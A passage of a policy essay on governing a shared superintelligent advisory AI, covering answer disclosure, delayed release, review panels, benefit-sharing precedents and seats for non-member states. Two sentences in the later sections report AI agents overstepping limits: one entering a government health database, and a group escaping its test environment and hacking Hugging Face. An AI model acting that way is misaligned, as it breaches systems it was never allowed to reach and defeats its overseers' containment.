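Secrecy can do harm as well. Bostrom notes that clumsy suppression attracts interest, as when the British government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir, and helped make it a bestseller. He also describes how markets can fail when one side knows more than the other. If a government might have asked the advisory AI what its oilfield was worth, buyers would suspect that it was selling because the answer was disappointing.

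### Publishing the questions but not the answers

A public list of questions would let outsiders object and give countries time to insure themselves. But the list could create attention hazards by pointing people to dangerous topics, and the asker would keep an advantage because rivals would see only the questions, not the answers.

A member could get around the rule with a vague title, such as "materials research" for a question about armour, or hide one important question among fifty dull ones. Auditors could compare a random sample of published titles with the full questions in the log. They could also check whether the listed questions account for all the computing time used. If the machines had run for 876 million chip-hours in a year and the listed questions accounted for only 800 million, the other 76 million would have to be explained.

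### Publishing after a delay

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires the laboratory to publish the results of its experimental and theoretical work or make them generally available. Member states, however, may withhold any of their own information if they think sharing it would harm their security. An AI consortium could not separate its results from its members' information as easily, since an answer about a member's ports would contain facts the member had supplied in confidence.

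CERN releases the data behind its results much later. In 2020 the four main experiments at its largest accelerator agreed to start releasing data about five years after collecting them (CERN, 2020). CMS, one of the four, releases half of its data after six years and the rest within ten, but no more than 20% while it still plans to collect similar data. ATLAS, another of the four, releases a quarter of the data from each multi-year run five years after the run ends, according to its *CERN Open Data Policy*. Intellectual Property Watch (2017) quotes a speaker who explained that immediate release would weaken the incentive to fund the experiments. An AI consortium would have the same problem if states that paid nothing could read every answer on the day it appeared.

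Astronomers usually wait less time for access to each other's data. Teams with smaller programmes on the Webb telescope have exclusive use of their data for 12 months by default, while large programmes normally get no exclusive period, according to STScI. According to STScI's *Exclusive Access Period*, teams can give up this period and the director can occasionally extend it, but project staff may use the data throughout to monitor the telescope. NASA could not abolish the period alone because its agreements with the European and Canadian space agencies specify one year, according to *NASA may unlock future James Webb Space Telescope data*.

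A year's delay before publication gives astronomers time to write a paper before a larger team does. A government with a grain forecast could use the same year to buy up the harvest. Hirshleifer points out that someone with private news has a strong incentive to buy first and publicise the news afterwards. The length of the delay should therefore depend on how quickly the asker could use the answer against others. Six months might be reasonable for a battery design, which takes years to turn into a product, but even a week would be too long for a market forecast.

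A member might also ask for one extension after another, or persuade the staff to publish a weaker answer when the date arrived. The consortium could easily count extensions, and it could make a substituted answer detectable with a hash function, a standard method that turns any text into a short string of characters. Changing even one word gives a different string. The consortium would publish the string on the day the system answered, and anyone could later check that the released text produced the same one. Before hashing the answer, the software would need to add random characters to it, which the consortium would later release with the text. Otherwise, an outsider could guess a short answer such as "yes" and test the guess against the string.

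Early use of an answer is harder to prove. Unusual grain purchases or a patent application shortly before the release date would justify an investigation, although the buyer might have relied on a good forecaster.

### Sharing answers with members only

The Treaty on Open Skies, which took effect in 2002, allowed its members to fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photograph military activity. Members had made about 1,500 flights by October 2019 (Congressional Research Service, 2019). Crews could not transmit data during a flight, and the film went into a sealed container in front of both sides (treaty text, University of Minnesota Human Rights Library). The country being photographed received a copy, and any other member could request one. An AI consortium could similarly send each answer to all members simultaneously, while officials from several countries watched the release.

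Because the photographs were not secret, governments could use them openly as evidence of unusual military activity. They can seldom do this with spy-satellite images, because publishing them would reveal how good the satellites are. But FIIA's *Turbulence in arms control* recounts that the United States accused Russia of using the photographs to plan possible attacks on critical infrastructure. The treaty allowed governments to use the images only for its own purposes, but nobody could check what analysts did with their copies.

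The United States left the Treaty on Open Skies in November 2020. Russia then demanded that the remaining members promise in writing not to pass images of its territory to the United States. Sixteen European members rejected the ultimatum, and Russia left in December 2021, according to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*. Russia said the refusal had contributed to its decision (*Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty*, Arms Control Today, 2021). The strongest member of an AI consortium could likewise leave and keep reading the others' answers through its allies.

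To trace leaks, the consortium could give each member a copy of an answer with slightly different wording. A government careful to avoid detection would rewrite the text or brief its ally in person. The consortium might then notice only an outsider's sudden progress on the same problem, which is weak evidence of a leak because outsiders also make discoveries on their own.

Members-only sharing works better when the information mainly helps states check on each other. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests sends readings from its worldwide sensors, and its own analysis, to any state that has signed the test-ban treaty and wants them. Each state decides for itself whether a tremor was a bomb, so a small country doesn't have to rely on a great power's word. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, the members also agreed to send data to tsunami warning centres. A charter for an advisory AI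 would need a similar exception for answers that could save lives outside the consortium.

In the 1960s, European governments chose different rules for two space organisations. The research organisation's convention, held by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1964), required it to publish its scientific results or make them generally available, though the scientists responsible could use the data first. Another convention in the FCDO collection, for the organisation that built rockets, promised free access only to member states. The rules may have differed because rockets can carry warheads.

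### Letting a panel withhold answers

The charter could have the consortium publish answers by default and let an independent panel withhold the dangerous ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency already withholds information in a similar way. Its inspectors see industrial processes that competitors would like to copy, and safeguards agreements generally forbid the agency to pass the details to other states. Its governing board receives the conclusions and as much detail as it needs. This protects the inspected country, but the other members have to trust conclusions they can't fully check. The agency's confidential reports also leak, and those on Iran have often reached journalists on the day the board received them.

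American patent law shows what can happen when the officials who want secrecy also decide whether to impose it. If the head of an interested government agency concludes that publishing an invention would harm national security, the patent office must issue a secrecy order (Federal Register, 2025). The order blocks the patent and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention. Each order lasts a year unless the agency renews it, but most agencies seem to renew theirs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 6,155 orders in force at the end of the 2023 fiscal year. Officials lifted 40 in the following year and imposed 356 new ones. Even when officials lift an order, a patent may not follow. According to the Federation, the patent office had no record of a patent on any of the inventions released from secrecy in 2018.

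The best evidence on the effects of secrecy orders comes from the Second World War, when the patent office issued more than 11,000 of them, covering about one in 25 applications. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) found that the orders probably kept sensitive technology hidden, since new terms from the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in print until the war ended. But firms that received many orders moved their patenting into other fields, and this shift lasted until at least 1960. Later inventors also built less on patents that had stayed secret for a long time. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019) reports that in an earlier version of the study, secret patents from 1945 received 15% more citations than those from 1940, which had generally stayed secret longer.

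Gross quotes an official account from 1945 that describes a "natural tendency" among reviewers to play it safe and leave orders in place. A consortium's panel would have the same incentive, because people would blame it for publishing a weapon design but wouldn't know if it had withheld a useful medicine. The charter could counter this by requiring the release of each withheld answer after a year unless new reviewers voted to keep it back. For a few answers, such as designs for nuclear explosives, it should instead require a vote to release them.

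The strongest member might try to have its useful answers classified as dangerous. To detect this, a second panel could review a random sample of withheld answers without knowing who asked for them. If the second panel would have released 30% of the strongest member's answers and 10% of everyone else's, the first panel would need to explain the difference.

The asker would gain much less from such a trick if the panel read every answer first and withheld dangerous ones from the asker as well. In the two-member game, nobody would then gain or lose anything. Two equal members would each give up an average of 0.5 per dangerous answer, while E would avoid an average loss of 2.4. That is a good trade for a small state and a reasonable one for equal members, who would fear each other less. The panellists would still know the answers, so they should read them only at a guarded site, and no government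 should be able to choose its own nationals for the panel.

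## Making promises to share benefits believable

A published answer is of little use to a country that can't act on it. A state with no vaccine factory can read the recipe for a new vaccine but must still wait for someone to sell it doses. Proposals for a consortium therefore often promise money, products or cheap use of the system as well. These promises help win cooperation, since a state that expects a share has less reason to build its own system or steal the weights. But the holders would make these promises before the system worked and have to keep them afterwards, when they might no longer need anyone's help.

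### Why the promise weakens as the prize grows

A promise to share AI profits can cost a company far more to keep than it did to make. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an AI company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it earned that much, it would owe the public $488 billion a year under the paper's formula. With those payments discounted at 10% a year and multiplied by the 1% chance, the promise costs the company about $650 million when it signs, roughly 60% more than the most generous corporate donor gave in 2015. If the profits arrive, keeping the promise from 2060 costs about $4.9 trillion at the same discount rate, some 7,500 times as much.

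A holder that acts only from self-interest will keep its promise if

C + P ≥ S

S is what the holder still owes, C is what it would lose if its partners stopped cooperating, and P is any penalty for breaking its word. Before the system works, C is large because the holder needs other countries' chips, money and engineers. Once it works, the superintelligent system could reduce C by explaining how to make the chips at home, and reduce P by explaining how to live with sanctions. Meanwhile, S grows with the profits.

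Promises to share may be easier to believe if superintelligence makes states much richer. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, think it could raise economic growth rates by several orders of magnitude. If a state's economy grew a hundredfold, 1% of its output would equal everything it produces today, and even a slightly generous government might give that much away. However rich it became, it would be less willing to share answers that could make a rival stronger, and the recipients would be relying on the character of whoever was in office.

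### What earlier regimes delivered

| Regime | Promise | Delivery | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | "Fullest possible exchange" of civilian nuclear technology | Aid from a voluntary fund of roughly €90 million a year | No amount in the treaty |
| Law of the Sea Convention, 1982 | Shared seabed revenue and technology | No mining royalties so far; weaker terms since 1994 | States with the technology stayed out |
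| Nagoya Protocol, 2010 | A negotiated share of benefits from genetic material | Little money; no reliable world total | Users turned to free digital data |
| WHO influenza framework, 2011 | $28 million a year, and about a tenth of vaccine output in a pandemic | Regular payments; vaccine share untested | Manufacturers keep needing samples |
| COVAX, 2020 | 2 billion vaccine doses by the end of 2021 | About 0.9 billion by then | Rich states bought first; India stopped exports |
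| Cali Fund, 2025 | Perhaps $1 billion a year | $7,085 by October 2026 | Payment is voluntary |
| Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | 20% of vaccine, drug and test output in a pandemic, at least half of it free | Nothing yet | Members still disagree on an annex |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires most of its members to forgo nuclear weapons, and Article IV promises them help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency provides part of this help. In the 1990s it helped Zanzibar wipe out the tsetse fly on its main island by releasing males sterilized with radiation. But members fund such projects through voluntary contributions, whereas a compulsory budget covers most of the cost of inspections. The voluntary contributions, at €90 million, come to one and a half cents for each of the six billion people in poorer countries.

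The main nuclear suppliers also agreed among themselves to restrict the technology for enriching uranium and extracting plutonium. In 2008 they exempted India from a rule that had barred most nuclear trade with it, so a state that had never joined the treaty got much of what Article IV offered members. The nuclear powers had a reason to keep giving the treaty's members some help, since any of them could leave and try to build a bomb. Poorer states would have similar leverage over an AI consortium only as long as they could credibly threaten to build or buy a rival system.

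### Vaccines and virus samples

COVAX was a joint effort by WHO, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the research coalition CEPI to buy Covid-19 vaccines for the whole world. Rich governments joined or praised it, but they also signed their own contracts with manufacturers in 2020, before COVAX had much money. COVAX then relied heavily on one Indian manufacturer, the Serum Institute. When infections surged in India in the spring of 2021, the government stopped most vaccine exports for months. Gavi's contract with the company gave it no power over the Indian government. COVAX had delivered nearly 2 billion doses by the time it closed at the end of 2023, so it kept much of its promise, but about two years late. A two-year delay in sharing a superintelligent adviser's answers could matter far more.

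The influenza framework has a better record. It arose from a dispute in 2007, when Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories because companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. Under the framework, adopted in 2011, manufacturers that use the laboratories together pay half the laboratories' running costs. Those that receive samples of potential pandemic viruses also sign contracts with WHO, in which vaccine makers typically promise about a tenth of their output in a pandemic. The companies rely on the same laboratories every year for the strains in ordinary flu vaccines, so they have a reason to keep paying. No flu pandemic has tested the vaccine contracts yet.

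The Pandemic Agreement would extend this model to other diseases. Participating manufacturers would sign binding contracts with WHO ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025). In a pandemic emergency, they would offer it 20% of their output as they produced it. They would donate at least 10%, and WHO could buy the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. All parts of the system would have to start at the same time, so countries wouldn't have to hand over samples first and hope for vaccines later.

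WHO's members adopted the agreement in May 2025, but it can't take effect until they agree on an annex setting out the details. In May 2026 they gave themselves another year to finish it (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, *WHA79*, 2026). They disagree mainly about contracts. *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that African states want manufacturers to sign before they see any data, while the European Union opposes standard contracts and calls this approach "transactional". Indonesia replied, for a group of developing countries, that both sides should know in advance what they had agreed to. In November the Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to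 finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirms that the members now aim to finish by May 2027.

Developing countries can insist on contracts because they have something that manufacturers will want in the next outbreak. The drafters of an AI charter could copy this timing. A country that supplied medical records or rare minerals for the project could ask for a signed contract before the first delivery and for something in return with each delivery.

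### Genetic data and the nearly empty fund

The Nagoya Protocol lets a country set terms before a foreign company uses its plants, animals or microbes. A company that wants an unusual bacterium from a hot spring negotiates with the government and may promise royalties. But researchers now publish genetic sequences in free databases, and a company can often work from the sequence without visiting the spring. A promise to share the income from one named AI model would have a similar loophole, because the holder could move its best customers to the next model.

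Governments created the Cali Fund to close the gap. It asks companies in industries such as drugs, cosmetics and plant breeding to pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue if they use this data. By the end of 2025, it had received $1,000 from one British company, according to the UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report 2025* (2026). Two more companies had paid by October 2026, which brought the total to $7,085, or 0.0007% of the billion dollars a year that the designers had mentioned.

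In the Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026), Juliette Landry of the think tank IDDRI says a company may ask why it should pay when its competitors don't. No country has a law that rewards payment. Companies also want assurances about how the fund will spend the money and fear that national governments will charge them again. The drug industry has also lobbied against the terms. Sherrington and Healy (2026), in *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules*, found that the industry's international federation had called for a "radical rethink" of the fund's rationale. The federation says the fund overlaps with existing law and is based on a misunderstanding of how companies discover medicines.

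At the October 2026 biodiversity conference in Armenia, the president's draft decision kept the same rates, which remain only indicative. The draft, in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, also asked for views on what counts as "direct and indirect use" of the data and proposed a working group that would report to the next conference. That conference will be in 2028, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026), so governments may still be discussing who should pay four years after agreeing to the fund.

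### Mining the deep seabed

The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention is the closest precedent for agreeing to share benefits that nobody has obtained yet. It declared the minerals of the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind and created an authority to license mining and share the proceeds. Mining companies would have had to sell their technology on fair terms to the authority's own mining company, the Enterprise, and member states would have financed the Enterprise's first mine.

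The United States and most other industrial countries stayed out. To bring them in, governments rewrote the terms in 1994, before anyone had mined commercially. The new agreement removed compulsory technology transfer and the duty to finance the Enterprise, and gave the main investors and consumers more power to block decisions. Most industrial countries then joined, but the United States did not. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up mining permits under American law, including for areas outside any country's jurisdiction.

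One part of the original bargain survived. A company or state that applies to explore for metallic nodules generally has to propose an area big enough for two mines and divide it into halves of equal estimated value. The authority then picks one half to reserve for developing countries or the Enterprise. The applicant has a reason to divide the area fairly, because it doesn't know which half it will keep. It also gives up the reserved half before it has earned anything. But small states rarely have mining ships, and a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, gained access to reserved areas through subsidiaries that Nauru and Tonga sponsored.

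The leading member of an AI consortium could divide computing capacity in the same way, into two data centres of equal power, and let the others choose. This would work for the machines, but it would not protect against a state that built a third data centre for itself.

### OpenAI's charter and its profit cap

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said that its main duty was to humanity and that it would use any influence over AGI for everyone's benefit. It also promised to stop competing with any careful project that came close to AGI first and to start helping it, but OpenAI would judge when that had happened. A year later the company, until then a pure nonprofit, began to take investors' money. As O'Keefe and colleagues describe, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they had put in. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

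In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, then worth around $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the price rose more than tenfold over 15 years. It kept the power to appoint the company's directors. The restructuring changed who would get the money in the most extreme outcome, although the charter's wording stayed the same.

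Suppose investors had put in $10 billion, with returns capped at 100 times their investment, and ignore employees' shares and the Foundation's right to extra ones. If the company were worth $500 billion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the old rules and $130 billion under the new ones. If it were worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit would get $9 trillion under the old rules and $2.6 trillion under the new ones. The new rules are better for the nonprofit up to a value of about $1.35 trillion and worse above that. Later investors had lower caps, so the real crossover was different. But the change reduced the public's claim in the case the cap was meant for, where a company had built something like a superintelligent adviser. The nonprofit's percentage can also fall further whenever OpenAI sells new shares to other investors.

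American states supervise charities, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed OpenAI's restructuring and obtained concessions. Nobody represented the rest of humanity, whom the charter was also meant to benefit. A farmer in Kenya, for example, had no contract with OpenAI and no right to sue.

O'Keefe and colleagues give an older example of beneficiaries who had no claim to the money. A mining company in the Belgian Congo had made a fortune from uranium for the first atomic bombs, and in 1946 it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor refused it because he didn't want to draw attention to the company's profits.

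### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause would replace a general duty to humanity with a contract and a formula. A company would sign while huge profits were still unlikely, and would owe money only if they came. The payment depends on the company's yearly profits as a share of world output:

| Part of the company's profits | Share it must give away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of world output | 0% |
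| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

With world output at about $120 trillion, a company that earned $1 trillion would pay nothing on the first $120 billion and 1% on the other $880 billion. It would owe $8.8 billion, or about a dollar for each person on Earth. The payments would become generous only on earnings above $1.2 trillion, but the small early payments would let everyone test the arrangement while little was at stake. They would also make it harder for the company to tell a court later that it had never meant to be bound.

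O'Keefe and colleagues also consider how a company might cheat, though they don't claim to have found every loophole. The company could move profits to a subsidiary, so the contract should count the whole group's profits. It could pay the money out to shareholders first, but company law generally forbids dividends that leave a firm unable to meet its debts. It could sell the AI system to a company that hadn't signed, but the sale price would count as profit.

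A bigger difficulty for an advisory AI is that its holder may not seek profits. A government that used the system to win a trade dispute or redesign its air force would gain a great deal but report no income. O'Keefe and colleagues note that the formula would need a different measure for holders that aren't for-profit companies, but they don't supply one. Computing time might work as that measure. A holder could owe outsiders one hour of use for every nine hours it used the system itself, for any purpose, and inspectors could check the chips without learning what questions were asked.

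### Ten dollars a person

In MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought, non-members in good standing would get their 10% of the equity without investing, and would split half of it equally and half by population. Assume that 150 states with six billion people in total qualify. A state of 200 million would get 5%/150, or 0.033%, from the equal half and, with a thirtieth of the population, 5%/30, or 0.167%, from the other half, for a total of 0.2%. If the project made profits of $1 trillion and paid them all out, the state would receive $2 billion, or $10 a person. A state of one million would get about $340 a person, because every state gets the same amount from the equal half regardless of population. The United States, with 52%, would receive $520 billion, or roughly $1,500 for each American, though it would also have paid for its shares.

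The non-members together would get $100 billion, more than eleven times what the Windfall Clause would yield on the same profits and almost half of what rich countries gave in aid in 2024. That would be a large sum for the poorest states, but $10 a person is little compensation for a state that could otherwise have built its own system.

Dividing a fixed 10% means that the members would save nothing by declaring one country to be in bad standing, because its share would go to the other non-members. They would be tempted instead to declare all shares void, or to leave few profits to divide. The draft sets no minimum payout, and a project that kept 90% of its profits to train larger models would pay the state of 200 million people only $1 a person.

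A worse problem is that the treaty is temporary, so its members would renegotiate the promise at about the time when the profits arrived and they needed outsiders least. MacAskill wants to avoid locking in decisions too early, which is reasonable for rules about safety or votes, but the charter could let the 10% continue unless most of the recipient states agreed to a change.

The draft also offers non-members cheap access to some models, respect for their sovereignty and "a fair share of newly-valuable resources", but gives no numbers for any of these. For a country facing an epidemic, being able to ask a guaranteed number of questions could easily be worth more than the dividend.

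### Devices that make a promise harder to break

An automatic trigger spares recipients from bargaining during a crisis. The World Bank tried one in 2017, when it sold bonds whose buyers would lose money if a pandemic met certain conditions. The bonds paid nothing for a large Ebola outbreak in Congo, because too few people had died in a second country. In 2020 they helped fund a payout of about $196 million for Covid-19, but only after the virus had spread around the world. The investors couldn't refuse to pay, because the bank already held their money. A trigger in an AI charter would be much weaker if the holder kept the money until the conditions were met, and a strong state could also dispute whether they had been met.

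Enforceable contracts have worked fairly well against companies, as the influenza payments show. They sometimes bind states too. After Argentina defaulted on its debts in 2001, some creditors refused a settlement and sued in New York. The court stopped Argentina from paying its other bondholders until it also paid the creditors who had sued, and in 2016 Argentina settled for billions of dollars because it wanted to borrow abroad again. The leading state in an AI consortium might never need a foreign lender, and its own parliament could pass a law cancelling the contract at home.

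Shares held by a trustee are harder to cancel quietly than a promise to pay, because the recipients would own something from the start and cancelling would mean taking it away. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a version in which a charity holds bonds that turn into shares once a company's profits pass a certain level. Foundations have owned large parts of successful companies for generations, so courts and accountants know how to handle such holdings. But OpenAI's restructuring shows that a trustee can agree to give up part of its claim, and the state where the company is based can still seize the shares. The recipients should be able to choose the trustee and veto any change to the terms.

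Payment in advance has the best record because it leaves less to promise. The Crop Trust, which supports seed collections around the world, uses the income from an endowment of $302 million, according to its *Donors and Funding Status 30 June 2026* (2026). Germany and the United States each gave over $80 million of that, and the money would stay in the fund even if either lost interest in seeds. But governments can freeze assets held in their countries, as Western governments did in 2022 with about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. A fund for an AI charter's recipients should therefore spread its assets over several countries, with little in the leading state.

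The founders cannot pay out a trillion dollars of future profits before earning them, but they could share computing capacity in advance. In the earlier example of a cluster with 100,000 chips, they could give a trustee 10,000 chips outside the leading state's territory, enough for about 100 hard questions a year. They could also hand over each new version of the system before using it themselves. If the leading state later broke its word, the recipients would keep the last version they had received. They would fall behind, perhaps quickly, but they could still ask questions. This arrangement would create another site that thieves could attack, and the leading state might refuse for that reason alone.

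## Giving states outside the consortium a say

A poor country could receive medicines, dividends and even its own chips from a consortium and still have no influence over what the members asked the system next. Suppose the members want to know how to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Bangladesh isn't a member, but the spraying might weaken its monsoon. The charter could give Bangladesh:

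- the answer, at the same time as the members or later
- a chance to comment before the members ask, and a written reply
- the right to propose its own question, such as what the spraying would do to its rice harvest
- the power to block the members' question or the release of the answer

Of these rights, only the power to block would let a state outside the consortium, such as Bangladesh, overrule a member, so the founders will resist it most. The usual arguments for giving outsiders a say support some of these rights much better than others.

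### Who deserves a voice, and who can demand one

One argument is that people who bear a risk should have a say in whether others take it. At a UN meeting in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres complained of an experiment on whole societies "without a plan, and without consent", according to UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*. Two months later, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an agent built by the American company OpenAI had got into a government health statistics database, as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports.

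If everyone whom a decision might affect deserves a vote on it, then nearly everyone deserves a vote on nearly everything, as the political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007. American interest rates affect Bangladesh, for example, but Bangladesh has no vote on them. A more modest version of the argument would give outsiders a say in proportion to the harm they might suffer. They could comment on most of the consortium's rules, but block only answers that might do them severe and lasting damage.

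A second argument is that giving outsiders influence would make the founders safer. Like the benefits for non-members in William MacAskill's draft for Forethought, it would give outsiders less reason to steal the weights or race. But this argument supports giving influence only to states that could do these things. Suppose a system of its own would be worth 100 to a state, and trying to build one would cost 5. A state with a 20% chance of success would expect to gain 15, so it would want benefits and influence worth at least that much before it agreed not to try. A state with a 1% chance would expect to lose 4, so it would stay out of the race anyway. Self-interest might therefore lead the founders to give China a say but not Barbados.

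The main argument against giving more states a say is that it would slow agreement. The conference that wrote the Law of the Sea Convention involved about 160 states and took nine years. MacAskill expects a small group to agree faster, as Intelsat's founders did. The nine founding countries he proposes have about 9% of the world's people, which he calls "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". He accepts this because he thinks a small group may be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control, and because the alternative is a single country making all the decisions.

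That is a fair defence of keeping votes and vetoes from outsiders, since the United States would probably refuse to join if 150 more governments could stop it. But it is a weak reason not to consult them, because consultation would place little burden on the United States. The draft contains no duty to consult, and its board would have seats only for countries that provide more than 1% of the investment. If the project cost $1 trillion, the price MacAskill expects for the largest single training run by 2030, a seat would cost $10 billion, close to a third of what Kenya's government spends in a year.

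### Where representation stood in 2026

An advisory body to the UN Secretary-General examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), such as those of the G7 and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Seven states took part in all of them, and 118 took part in none. Natorski (2025) also notes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that only a few states participate continuously in the most important efforts.

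China has since created an eighth initiative, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It had 38 founding members by November, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). At least four of them, China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, already belonged to one of the other seven through the G20. WAICO therefore brought in at most 34 of the 118 absent states, leaving at least 84. Counting the looser declarations from the AI summits in Paris and New Delhi would lower that number.

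Participation was much broader at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, 163 countries sent delegations and only about 30 UN members did not. But the Dialogue can't make binding decisions. Its co-chairs recorded calls for poorer countries to gain the capacity to develop and govern AI as well as use it. The delegates will meet again in New York in May 2027.

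The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives outsiders information rather than influence. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, and no country may have more than two nationals on it. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Guterres describing the report as independent science "drawn from every region". In September the panel published details of how a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and hacked the software platform Hugging Face. A small country commenting on a consortium's plans would need this kind of help, because it may have no experts who can tell whether a question is dangerous.

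WAICO has its headquarters in Shanghai and is independent of the UN (Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026)). Its first 29 members signed the agreement in July. Xi Jinping called it an answer to the Global South, and Guterres, who attended the launch, said that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). A Council of members makes decisions and may admit observers, and a Secretariat carries out the Council's decisions (SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*).

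WAICO gives countries such as Ethiopia, Cameroon and Laos a place in an AI organisation, but China proposed it, hosts it and has by far the strongest AI industry among its members. If it ever ran a shared system, China would have the advantages over the other members that the United States would have in MacAskill's project. Eight months before the launch, a report for the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), welcomed the plan for WAICO while arguing for a system centred on the UN. It is still unclear how the two would fit together. The law professor Magliveras (2026) suggests that WAICO might take part in the UN's discussions if it succeeded in writing binding rules.

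### What leaders asked for in September

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, up from five speeches four years earlier. It came up more often than climate change or human rights (Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026)). *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects the positions of eleven governments, which wanted quite different things.

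Barbados came closest to demanding a vote. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every state should have had the chance to shape the rules for a technology that will affect them all. Türkiye wanted a UN convention. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access. The Democratic Republic of Congo and South Africa linked their demands to the minerals they supply, which give them bargaining power. India defended each nation's right to develop its own models, so it might prefer freedom from a consortium's limits to a seat on its board. Nigeria and Argentina were more worried about restrictions than about AI itself. Pakistan took calls to slow down seriously but said that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

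A single delegate could hardly speak for every state outside the consortium. The holder of a seat for "the developing world" would have to choose between Nigeria's position and Türkiye's when they differed, and a founding member that wanted support could pick whichever outside state already agreed with it.

The declaration led by Finland and Norway shows that some states inside and outside the proposed consortium can agree. Its 22 signatories came from 20 states and the European Commission (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The states included Kenya, South Africa and four of MacAskill's nine founders: Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands. The signatories asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Kazakhstan signed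 both this declaration and the WAICO agreement.

Neither the United States nor China signed. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". But the two governments reached a narrow bilateral deal on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Washington therefore objects more to giving every state influence than to foreign influence itself.

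The week also showed how a host country can decide who gets heard. Xinhua reports that American visa restrictions kept the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, from travelling to New York for the second year running. If a consortium consulted outsiders only in person, on its strongest member's territory, that member could decide which of them took part.

### Seats on existing boards

International funds have tried several ways of seating countries that pay little or nothing.

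| Board | Seats | Rule if members can't reach consensus |
|---|---|---|
| IMF | 25 directors, seven for single countries and 18 for groups | Weighted votes, with each group's votes cast together |
| Green Climate Fund | 12 for developed countries, 12 for developing ones | Four-fifths of the votes, and fewer than four opponents in either half |
| Montreal Protocol's ozone fund | Seven for developed countries, seven for developing ones | Two-thirds of the votes, and a majority in each half |
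| Global Fund (AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria) | Ten for donors, ten for recipients and civil society | Two-thirds of each half |

The IMF keeps its board small by having groups of countries share a director, but the weaker countries in a group can end up with little influence. Barbados shares a director with Canada, Ireland and nine other Caribbean states. Canada has about two-thirds of the group's votes, and the director is by custom Canadian. Since a director can't split the group's votes, an objection from Barbados doesn't affect the vote unless the Canadian director adopts it. Sub-Saharan Africa had only two directors for more than 40 countries until it gained a third in 2024.

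Dividing a board equally between donors and recipients protects recipients much better, as the double majority does at the Global Environment Facility, but it also makes deadlock more likely. In July 2018 the Green Climate Fund's board spent days arguing over its agenda and approved no projects, and the fund's executive director resigned. The board had no voting procedure then and adopted its present one a year later. The ozone fund's board is divided the same way and has worked smoothly by consensus for more than thirty years, probably because its members agreed on the goal and knew roughly what it would cost to replace each chemical. Choosing questions for a superintelligent adviser would be more like the climate fund's work, because the stakes would be high and members would agree on few priorities.

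The Global Fund gives seven of its twenty votes to developing countries and three to non-governmental groups, one of which represents people living with the diseases. Any four of these ten votes can block a decision. A country normally applies for funding through a national committee that includes charities and patients as well as officials, so the health ministry can't write the request alone. States outside the consortium could propose questions to an advisory AI in the same way, through committees that included hospitals, universities and farmers.

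### What a seat changes

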